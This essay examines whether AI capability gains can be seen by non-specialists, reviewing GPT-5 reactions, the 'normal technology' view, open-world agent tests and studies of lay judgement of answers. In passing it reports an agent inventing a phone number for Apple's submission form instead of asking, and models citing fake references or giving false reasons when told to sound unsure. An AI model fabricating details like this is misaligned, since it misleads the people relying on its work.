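An outsider who knows that a model is right 80% of the time on questions like theirs can reasonably be 80% confident in each answer, but can't tell which ones are wrong. Knowing the overall accuracy may be enough for a voter who wants to know how fast AI is improving, though it is much less help to a patient who needs one particular answer to be right.

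## The view that gains nobody notices should be discounted

That voter still has to trust whoever measured the accuracy, and the companies that sell AI models often measure it themselves. Sceptics give such measurements little weight until the gains appear in results that outsiders can observe. Similarly, if a carmaker announced a much better engine and drivers noticed no difference in speed, fuel bills or repairs, most people would sooner doubt the carmaker than the drivers.

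### The disappointment over GPT-5

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a summary on his website, Newport writes that GPT-5 was slightly better than earlier models at some things and worse at others. More than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Newport quotes the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who had predicted such a disappointment for years and called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

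Newport has a technical explanation for this. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text. He told NPR, in *Bubbling questions about the limitations of AI* (2025), that a 2020 paper had plotted how much models should improve as they grew, and that GPT-3 and GPT-4 matched its curve. After GPT-4, improvement fell below the curve, and companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular tasks. On his account, scores kept rising because companies trained models on the kinds of tasks in the tests, while general usefulness rose much less.

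Marcus said that few companies seemed to find 2025 models much more useful than 2024 models, despite the newer models' better scores. Companies have money at stake, and some employ specialists who can tell a better answer from a worse one, so their opinion should count for more than a casual user's. But Marcus was giving his impression of the companies he had heard from, and he had expected to be disappointed.

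Scores have risen a lot since Newport wrote, as the FrontierMath results show. He could reply that they rose in the areas where training for the test is easiest.

### Not real, narrow, or unimportant

A sceptic who says a new model is no better may mean that the gain isn't real, that it's real but narrow, or that it's real but makes no difference to most people. Different evidence bears on each complaint.

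Benchmark scores can rise without a real gain in ability, as they may have done on SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that developers can optimize for any task precise enough to use in a benchmark. But benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when an agent that could do the task gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots.

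AI systems produced new mathematics in 2026, some of it with formal proofs. This is strong evidence that the gain is real, at least in mathematics. A model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof without anyone having to trust the company that sells the model. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests measuring AI systems on unsolved problems instead of benchmarks with known solutions.

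New theorems don't show that the gain is broad. Computers can check formal proofs automatically, so mathematics is one of the fields where Newport's account would lead us to expect progress. Improvement on messy tasks that nobody had trained the model to do would be better evidence of a broad gain. New theorems also don't show that the gain matters to most people, whose work and health would be much the same without those theorems.

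The economic evidence so far mostly favours the sceptics. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that the case for AI as a normal technology seemed to fit much of the evidence. He noted that economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures show that AI hadn't yet transformed the economy, but they don't measure whether models had become better at chemistry.

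### Invention, application and adoption

Thompson took the phrase "normal technology" from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but gradually. They distinguish between invention, innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and diffusion, the spread of that product through society. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model. Creating the model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

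A benchmark score measures only the model. Narayanan warns in his lecture slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. A law firm that sees no benefit from a better model may have a poor research tool, or a good one that its lawyers haven't learned to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the inference that many people drew from GPT-5. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they call it strange that interest in their view surged after the release. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change support for their view. They also report that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. They cite this as evidence of slow adoption, but it also weakens the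 argument based on users' disappointment, because hardly anyone before GPT-5 was regularly using the models in which Lovely had seen the gains.

Both men say what would count against their view. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says an agent that could reliably do something like shopping or planning a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. He would also change many of his views if AI companies were rapidly letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money. In the guide, he and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, a prediction anyone can check against the results.

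They went further in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written in November 2025 with the *AI 2027* team, who had forecast rapid and radical change. The paper says the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within a decade, companies build and deploy AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans. Both groups also expected that AI systems would still not be discovering new science independently in early 2029. The new mathematics already casts some doubt on that expectation, if mathematics counts as science.

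Newport doesn't say in his post or the NPR interview what would change his mind. But he told NPR that models weren't reliable enough for businesses to put them in control of software, so agents that did this dependably would prove him wrong. One could test Marcus's remark by asking companies whether each new generation of models is much more useful to them than the last.

### Can anything refute the invisibility argument?

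Sceptics can make the same demand of their opponents. When a user finds a new model disappointing, a supporter can reply that the user isn't expert enough to see the gain. If the user is an expert, the supporter can say that the user asked the wrong question or used the wrong version. If supporters can dismiss every possible complaint this way, we learn nothing from their claim that the model has improved.

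Something similar happened in the comments under Newport's post. A reader with a PhD in a very specialized field wrote that ChatGPT was terrible at nearly everything they had trained to do. Another reader promised that the newer GPT-5 Thinking would be a huge improvement and that the $200-a-month version would blow them away. The specialist tried GPT-5 Thinking on a puzzle from work. They said its answer was possibly better than an older model's, but called it "a lot of confident BS". The answer cited fake references attributed to the person who had asked the specialist the question. A determined supporter could still say that the specialist should try the $200 version.

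The charge is fair against anyone who argues like that, but the invisibility argument doesn't have to take this form. It implies that disappointment is poor evidence when it comes from non-specialists and good evidence when it comes from specialists. To use invented rates, suppose a non-specialist would report no improvement 95% of the time if there were none, and 90% of the time even if there were a large one. One such report should lower a 50% belief in the gain only to 49%. If the same report came from a specialist who had put hard questions to both models and would miss a large gain only 10% of the time, it should lower that belief to about 10%.

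A failure to notice a gain isn't evidence that the gain exists, so people who claim an unnoticed gain is real need other evidence. A seller's claim about the gain is no more reliable just because customers can't check it.

The argument would be weakened if specialists compared old and new models' answers to hard questions in their own field, without knowing which model wrote which, and saw no improvement. Supporters would have to agree beforehand on who counts as a specialist, or they could always demand a better one. If non-specialists accepted correct answers far more often than fluent wrong ones, that would refute the claim about discernment but not the claim about exposure.

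The disappointed specialist gives a little evidence on the other side. They edit a journal that receives more and more AI-generated articles. They quickly see that the ones in their own areas are rubbish, but the others "often seem good at a glance" and waste the editors' time. This is one anonymous person's experience, though that person has no wish to defend AI.

### Open-world evaluations

Narayanan told Cotra that people tend to judge AI by "pure benchmarks or pure vibes", and that researchers should develop methods between the two. His and Kapoor's main attempt is open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one or a few long real-world tasks and study in detail what it did. Researchers may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, as long as they record each intervention.

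For their first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, posted a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The test cost roughly $1,000, of which about $25 was spent on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. People stepped in five times, but the agent was at fault only once, when it couldn't find login details it already had.

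Anyone can see whether an app is in the App Store, so the result meets the sceptics' demand for something outsiders can observe. It also counts somewhat against Newport's view that models couldn't handle controlling software, although one success doesn't establish the reliability he asked for. But Apple's approval didn't reveal that the published app's sound switch did nothing, or that, according to the logs, the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one.

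Companies run similar demonstrations themselves. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues noted that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that simple operating systems are common student projects with code available online. Google didn't release the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss all such tests as hype, and they want independent evaluators to run them and publish the evidence.

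Publishing the evidence doesn't remove the need for expertise. Kapoor and colleagues concede that open-ended tasks usually lack a simple pass mark, and that judging the results takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time. A few runs also aren't enough to rank agents reliably, so the method is better at showing what AI can do than how much it has improved.

People can also agree about what a system made but disagree about how impressive it is. Kapoor and colleagues describe the reaction when Anthropic used a team of agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Enthusiasts compared the result with what earlier agents could do and saw months of expert work done in days, while critics judged it worse than what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

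For a later paper from the same project, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but Kirgis and colleagues describe the papers as unambiguously poor.

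This is good evidence that the agents fell well short of publishable research on those two questions. It provides little evidence about whether they had improved, because nobody graded an older agent's attempt at the same questions. Testing that would require grading papers from old and new agents without knowing which was which.

### The cost of waiting

By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, new products, changes in how people work and regulation all take time, so a real gain may not show for years. That is a reason not to wait for visible results. Their guide mentions air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. Gains in research can take even longer to show. If a model helps chemists find a promising molecule, patients will see no benefit until the drug has passed years of trials, which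 most drugs fail.

Sceptics can fairly object that "you will see it later" is as hard to refute as "you are not expert enough to see it". Supporters can answer by saying what should become visible and by when. People disagree about how long the delay should be. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that advanced AI won't be slow to spread once it exists.

The harm from waiting also depends on who is waiting. Someone choosing a chatbot subscription loses little by ignoring improvements they can't see. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers who misuse AI don't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. If an official ignored a gain in AI's hacking ability until outsiders noticed it, the first sign might be an attack.

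## Tests of whether non-specialists can pick out the right answer

Several experiments have shown people difficult questions, or answers to them, in subjects where they had little or no training. The results bear on the claim that most people couldn't judge an AI system's answers to the hardest questions. People generally had a slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in subjects they didn't know, and did much better in subjects they had studied.

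### Half an hour per question and free use of the web

The best-known evidence comes from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark on which Lovely saw models overtake specialists. David Rein and seven colleagues published it in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that people outside the field couldn't find the answer by searching. Other specialists, who held or were working towards PhDs in the same field, then answered the questions, and so did skilled people from outside it. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes these non-specialists as PhD candidates in other subjects. They could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

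The non-specialists got 34% right, and the specialists got 65%. Random guessing would have scored 25%. According to LabIndex, a website that collects benchmark results, the specialists' score rises to 74%, not counting clear mistakes they later recognized.

A small calculation makes the first two figures easier to interpret. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. The expected score is

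k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 34% then corresponds to a k of 12%, and a score of 65% to a k of 53%. Clever people from other fields could in effect work out about one question in eight with half an hour and a search engine.

Sources disagree about which questions the 34% and 65% cover. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes them to the main set of 448 questions. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* attributes them to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that companies usually quote when they release a model. The Diamond attribution is probably wrong because, according to *Sanity Checks*, that subset contains only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists answered wrongly. This selection raises the specialists' score and lowers the non-specialists' score, and LabIndex lists the specialists' score on Diamond as 81.3%.

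The selection rule also makes Diamond poor evidence about non-specialists, because a question was included only if most of the non-specialists who tried it got it wrong. If three people guess at random on a question with four options, at least two of them will be wrong about 84% of the time. The rule therefore keeps most questions on which non-specialists can only guess, and removes many that they can work out. The larger set is better evidence, although its questions were also written to defeat people with a search engine. Non-specialists would presumably score higher on graduate questions not designed to do this.

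From the New World objects that GPQA measures the ability to retrieve obscure information and is weak evidence of reasoning ability. If so, non-specialists might be much better at checking answers than at finding them, since an obscure fact is easy to look up once someone has named it. But many GPQA questions seem to need several steps of scientific reasoning, and looking up one fact wouldn't confirm the rest of the solution.

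### From answering questions to judging answers

The GPQA volunteers chose their own answers and never judged an AI system's, so the experiment gives no hit rate or false acceptance rate. One can still work out how they would have done as judges if they had accepted a model's answer only when it matched their own.

A non-specialist who is right 34% of the time would accept 34% of the model's correct answers. If this person's mistakes and the model's are spread evenly over the three wrong options, their answers would match on a third of the questions that both got wrong. The person would then accept 22% (0.66/3) of the model's wrong answers. Discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, would be 0.12. By the same calculation, a specialist would accept 65% of the correct answers and about 12% of the wrong ones, for a discernment of 0.53.

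GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and Artificial Analysis now ranks GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3%. Vals AI, another company that tests models, has archived the benchmark. Scores have little room left to rise, since some of the reference answers are probably wrong. Over that period, the share of model answers accepted by a specialist who judged them by solving the questions would have risen by about 31 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for a non-specialist. Both estimates use the rates from the larger set, and the difference would be greater on Diamond itself.

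Most people instead judge a chatbot by reading its answer and the reasoning behind it. A good explanation may let a chemist from another branch confirm a result they couldn't have derived, but a fluent wrong one may persuade someone who would otherwise have guessed correctly. GPQA can't show which effect is larger, so it is strong evidence that non-specialists can't solve these problems and weaker evidence that they can't judge solutions.

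### Undergraduates and a short proof

Researchers in mathematics education were studying how people judge finished arguments long before chatbots. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed eight undergraduates four arguments that previous students had written. Each was supposed to prove that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The undergraduates were studying to be mathematicians or mathematics teachers. All had taken calculus and were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs.

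The theorem has a short proof. If n is not a multiple of 3, it equals 3k + 1 or 3k + 2 for some integer k. Its square is 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Either way, the square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it isn't a multiple of 3. The students tried to prove the theorem themselves before they saw the four arguments, and two succeeded.

Of the four arguments, only (b) was valid. Argument (c) goes from n² = 3x to n × n = 3x and then, without justification, to the conclusion that 3 divides n. The same steps with 4 in place of 3 would prove that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false, since 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. Argument (d) starts with the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3 but then writes n = 3m, which is what it has to prove. The rest shows only that if n is a multiple of 3, so is n².

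Each of the eight students talked through the four arguments one by one, then reviewed them all and had to give a final verdict on each. The table shows how many students accepted each argument as a proof.

| Argument | Is it a proof? | Accepted at first | Accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | No | 3 | 3 |
| (b) | Yes | 5 | 8 |
| (c) | No | 1 | 2 |
| (d) | No | 4 | 1 |

At first, the students accepted the valid proof five times out of eight (a hit rate of 0.63) and the invalid ones eight times out of 24 (a false acceptance rate of 0.33), for a discernment of 0.29. By the end, the hit rate was 1 and the false acceptance rate was 0.25, for a discernment of 0.75.

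Selden and Selden describe the first result more pessimistically. Only 46% of the initial verdicts were correct, and they remark that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. But that percentage counts the nine "unsure" answers as failures. Of the other 23 verdicts, 15 were correct. The sample is too small to show whether the students did better than chance. Even treating all 32 verdicts as independent, the margin of error on the initial discernment is almost 40 points either way, so the true value could easily be zero.

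The final result probably overstates how well the students could judge the arguments on their own. The interviewer, who was also their teacher, asked questions, explained conventions and encouraged them to keep thinking, though she never told them which arguments were valid. One student went from one correct judgment to four. She first accepted argument (d), but after the interviewer kept asking about it, she fell silent for half a minute and then said she didn't think it was a proof. She evidently knew enough to find the error but hadn't used that knowledge on her first reading. Someone reading a chatbot's answer alone usually has nobody to prompt them with such questions.

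More time didn't always help either. Another student spent 15 minutes on argument (a) and wrongly accepted it, objecting only to a slip in the notation. Five of the eight students complained about the notation in that argument, but only two pointed out that it treats an expression of the form "3 times something, plus 1" as divisible by 3. Selden and Selden conclude that the students mostly checked local details and paid less attention to whether the argument as a whole proved the theorem.

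Hit rates and false acceptance rates don't reveal this problem, because a judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that most experiments on checking AI answers record only whether the judge's verdict was right. A student who rejected argument (a) for its untidy notation would get full credit in such an experiment, but would probably accept the same argument if the notation were tidied.

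Later research has mostly agreed that people with some mathematical training are unreliable at judging whether an argument is a valid proof. In the introduction to a study of proof checking, Weber (2008) writes that both mathematics majors and mathematics teachers lack this ability. Selden and Selden are more hopeful about training, because they attribute the students' difficulties largely to a lack of relevant experience.

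The eight students knew more mathematics than most people, and the arguments were only a few lines long, which suggests the general public would do worse on a research-level derivation. The exact figures are not very reliable, though, because they come from eight people at one university.

### Physics students and ChatGPT's explanations

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, tested students in a situation closer to reading a chatbot's answer. In February 2023 they gave three physics questions to 102 first- and second-year students at the University of Göttingen and analysed the ratings of 97. Each question came with four explanations in random order, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three, all of them wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth,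 which was correct. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on several points, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score for scientific accuracy and another for language.

On the easiest question, about rolling motion, the students recognized the correct explanation without much trouble. They rated its accuracy 4.0 on average, and their average of 2.6 across all four explanations implies about 2.1 for ChatGPT's three. The implied difference in language ratings was much smaller, about 4.1 against 3.6, so the students found ChatGPT's explanations fairly well written but marked them down heavily for their physics. But most of the students had seen this question and its solution in an exercise a few weeks earlier, so some may have remembered the answer.

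The hardest question was about scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. When someone stirs the water and removes the spoon, the scraps gather in the middle, although one might expect the rotation to fling them outwards. They gather there because friction slows the water near the bottom, which sets up a second, weaker circulation. Water flows outwards near the top, down the sides and inwards along the bottom, carrying the scraps with it. In one of its explanations, ChatGPT attributed this to buoyancy and said that the scraps settle in the middle because of "the natural balancing of the currents", which sounds like physics but doesn't explain why the scraps move inwards.

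Of the wrong explanations in the study, the students rated that one closest to the correct explanation. The paper's abstract says they rated the two equally good, but the detailed results show a statistically significant difference in accuracy, with the correct explanation scoring higher. The students saw no clear difference in language.

The students also estimated how many points out of six they would have earned on each question in an exam. On the first two questions, students who expected to do well saw a larger difference between the correct explanation and ChatGPT's, which is consistent with discernment depending on expertise. Their estimates accounted for 14% of the variation in that difference on the first question and 11% on the second. On the third question, the estimates were unrelated to the difference students saw. That problem was new to most of them, so their confidence may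 have had little basis.

This is useful evidence, but the link with expertise rests on students' self-assessments, and people often overestimate how well they would do in an exam. The physics staff who tried the questions beforehand distinguished more sharply between right and wrong explanations than the students did, but there were only a handful of them. The task may also have been easier than ordinary use of a chatbot, because students saw four explanations of the same phenomenon, and a correct explanation is easier to recognize beside three bad ones than on its own. On the other hand, the first-year students took only 14 minutes on average to complete a survey that included 12 explanations, so they can't have studied any of them for long.

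h and f can't be calculated from the results because the students rated each explanation instead of accepting or rejecting it. Dahlkemper and colleagues found that ratings for language and accuracy tended to rise together. On the second question, about waves, controlling for the language ratings roughly halved the measured effect of which explanation students were rating on the accuracy rating. The students may have judged accuracy partly by how well an explanation was written, or they may have found the correct explanation clearer because it made sense.

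### Lay readers and medical advice

The study whose participants had the least training was *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, and had GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, write its own answers. Four doctors marked each of GPT-3's answers as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these marks to divide the answers into high-accuracy and low-accuracy groups.

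In the experiment that bears most closely on discernment, 96 people recruited online each read ten questions, with one answer per question, without knowing who had written the answers. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid. Taking these rates as h and f gives a discernment of 0.08. Each percentage is based on roughly 320 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, discernment would probably lie between 0.04 and 0.12, but the uncertainty is larger because the same people and the same answers appear many times.

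The estimate is close to the 0.05 for the two invented non-specialists in the earlier table, though these readers were far more trusting than either of them. If a model went from 40% to 80% high-accuracy answers, readers like these would accept about 90% of its answers before the change and 93% after.

An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group because three of the four doctors thought it only possibly accurate, so some answers in that group may have been vague or incomplete instead of false. The 87% figure therefore doesn't mean that people accepted 87% of false medical claims. Readers might have been better at telling clearly correct answers from clearly wrong ones. The doctors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them more harshly than doctors who didn't.

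One question shows why readers had so little basis for judging the answers. Somebody asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described how a tube between the ribs draws the air out. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might improve the condition but that this was "not guaranteed". A reader who doesn't know what causes the condition can't tell what is wrong with that reply, and its caution may even make it sound responsible.

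Readers judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid, fewer than the low-accuracy AI answers, although that difference could be due to chance. They also said the doctors' answers were harder to understand. Some of those answers were abrupt and full of typing errors, which may have made them less credible. The comparison is weaker evidence about readers' ability to recognize correct answers than it seems, because nobody had established that the doctors' answers were all correct. When other doctors compared the two kinds without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

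In a separate experiment, Shekar and colleagues asked people whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer, and participants guessed correctly about half the time. Someone can fail to identify an answer's author and still notice that the answer is wrong, though news reports often confuse the two abilities. Participants were about as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right. If the same is true when people judge whether an answer is correct, they can't make up for being bad at it by relying only on the judgments they feel sure of.

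The readers were also imagining themselves as patients. A real patient would have more reason to check the advice and could ask further questions, but might be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

### Studies with newer models

GPT-3 and the ChatGPT of early 2023 were far weaker than today's systems, so these experiments can't show how often non-specialists would accept a wrong answer from a current model.

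Studies of how people check AI answers often use easy problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 American undergraduates each reviewed ten worked solutions, some with deliberate errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people judged whether an AI solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, marked the step where it went wrong. Both experiments used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Every undergraduate in the first experiment had taken a mathematics course beyond high school, so they could have solved the problems themselves. Experiments like these measure how carefully people read and whether a clearer layout helps, but they can't show what happens when the reader doesn't know the subject.

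*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions chosen to be hard for people without specialized knowledge. In one of its two studies, 192 people recruited online estimated the probability that each of two possible answers was correct, before and after talking to a 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. In the other study, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online, which made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

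A person who accepted everything GPT-4 said would have been right 75% of the time. Even beating the model doesn't prove that someone can evaluate its reasoning. If a person knows the answer to 20% of the questions and defers to the model on the rest, and the model does equally well on both kinds of question, the person will be right on 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75, or 80%, of them. They would beat the model without ever finding a flaw in an argument about something they didn't already know. In an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment and think that deferring to the model on unfamiliar questions may explain part of the result.

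Non-specialists who can judge answers only to the few questions they could answer themselves have less to contribute as models improve, because models increasingly get those questions right too. To test whether people can recognize right answers beyond their own competence, researchers need to separate the questions people could already answer from those they couldn't.

Searches of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which non-specialists judged complete, research-level derivations by current models. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that amateur mathematicians submitted some of the complete proofs in a challenge involving open conjectures, and interprets this as a sign that AI can lower the barrier to parts of mathematical research. But an amateur can submit a correct proof without being able to tell that it is correct. Estimating how well these amateurs could tell would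 require knowing how many wrong proofs they had believed and how many correct ones they had discarded. The organizers found that sorting good proofs from bad ones was itself a serious challenge, and they built an AI-assisted system to help.

Some of the material for a proper experiment already exists. *FindTheFlaws* includes flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, written to mislead non-experts, and correct solutions that specialists have checked. Recchia and colleagues tested how well AI models and specialists could find the errors. Researchers could give the same solutions to non-specialists, with as much time and web access as the GPQA volunteers had, and ask them whether each solution is correct and where any error is.

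Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If the true rates resembled those of the trusting non-specialist in the earlier table, measuring discernment to within five points would take about 600 verdicts on correct solutions and 600 on wrong ones, or 600 hours of reading at half an hour each. Including wrong answers from both an old model and a new one would take longer, but it would show whether errors have become harder for non-specialists to notice as models have improved.

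## What persuades a reader who cannot check the reasoning

Readers who can't follow an argument can still notice how long it is, how sure it sounds, and whether it contains equations or references. These features help only if they are more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. If a reader accepts every answer with references and rejects the rest, and 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have references, the reader's discernment (the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted) is 0.50. If 90% of wrong answers also have references, discernment is 0.

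### Irrelevant neuroscience and a meaningless equation

Psychologists were studying how people respond to such features well before chatbots. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues published experiments in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones merely restated the finding (*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*). Some explanations of each kind also contained neuroscience that was irrelevant to the argument. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the added jargon mostly put what readers already knew about the finding into terms of the brain. Such an explanation might be that people forget names because the brain circuits for names fail to retrieve them.

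Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience. Neuroscience experts did not, and sometimes found them less satisfying. In a related study described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people choosing between a good explanation and a bad one usually picked the good one, but they had trouble when only the bad one contained neuroscience. They had an easier task than someone reading a proof in an unfamiliar field, because a careful reader can spot a circular explanation without special training.

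Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) on 200 Americans who reported having a postgraduate degree. Each read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applications. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence containing an equation for "sequential effects", adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

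Participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 84 people with degrees in the humanities or social science rated it 6.6 points higher, and the 31 with degrees in other subjects such as education rated it 13.9 points higher. The 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the paper's own abstract, Eriksson groups medicine with the fields that showed no effect, but only 16 participants had medical degrees, too few to tell whether the equation affected their ratings.

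People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. This suggests that knowing what research papers look like doesn't make up for not understanding the mathematics, although Eriksson concedes that something other than mathematical training may separate the groups. The effect was modest compared with the variation between individuals. Both papers were sound, so nobody came to believe anything false.

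### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people can judge an AI answer from its explanation (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024). They gave multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. Participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, read the models' answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

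The researchers also measured the models' internal confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which users normally don't see. They then calculated the AUC, which is how often a randomly chosen correct answer would receive higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect judgment. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the models' internal confidence, and about 0.59 or 0.60 for people reading the models' ordinary explanations.

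For a judge who only accepts or rejects answers, the AUC equals

(1 + h − f)/2

so an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a discernment of 0.18, and one of 0.75 to a discernment of 0.50. The models had much better information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong than their explanations gave to readers.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave no explanation, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation.

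People also trusted an answer much less when it expressed uncertainty. But a developer can choose a model's tone separately from its answer, as one of the physics questions shows. A moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the task is to identify what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When told to sound unsure, it gave a false reason to doubt that answer, writing that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", although two carts stuck together must move in the same direction.

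A model's tone helps readers judge its answers when it matches the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses whose tone matched that confidence, and people were then better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, though, because knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough to find the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

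In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people who expected to do well in a subject were not noticeably better at judging the model's answers in it. This doesn't contradict Weisberg and Eriksson's findings, because they compared people by their training. The people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rated their own knowledge, and few of them were probably specialists.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

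Some features do help readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their analysis plan before collecting data. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants weren't told this. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers produced the explanations with ChatGPT and found the sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine.

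The table counts a participant as accepting an answer if their own final answer agreed with it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

The negative numbers arise because the researchers kept only yes-or-no and either-or questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Most people's hunches therefore favoured the wrong answer. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves, but even those differences are uncertain by roughly 10 points either way.

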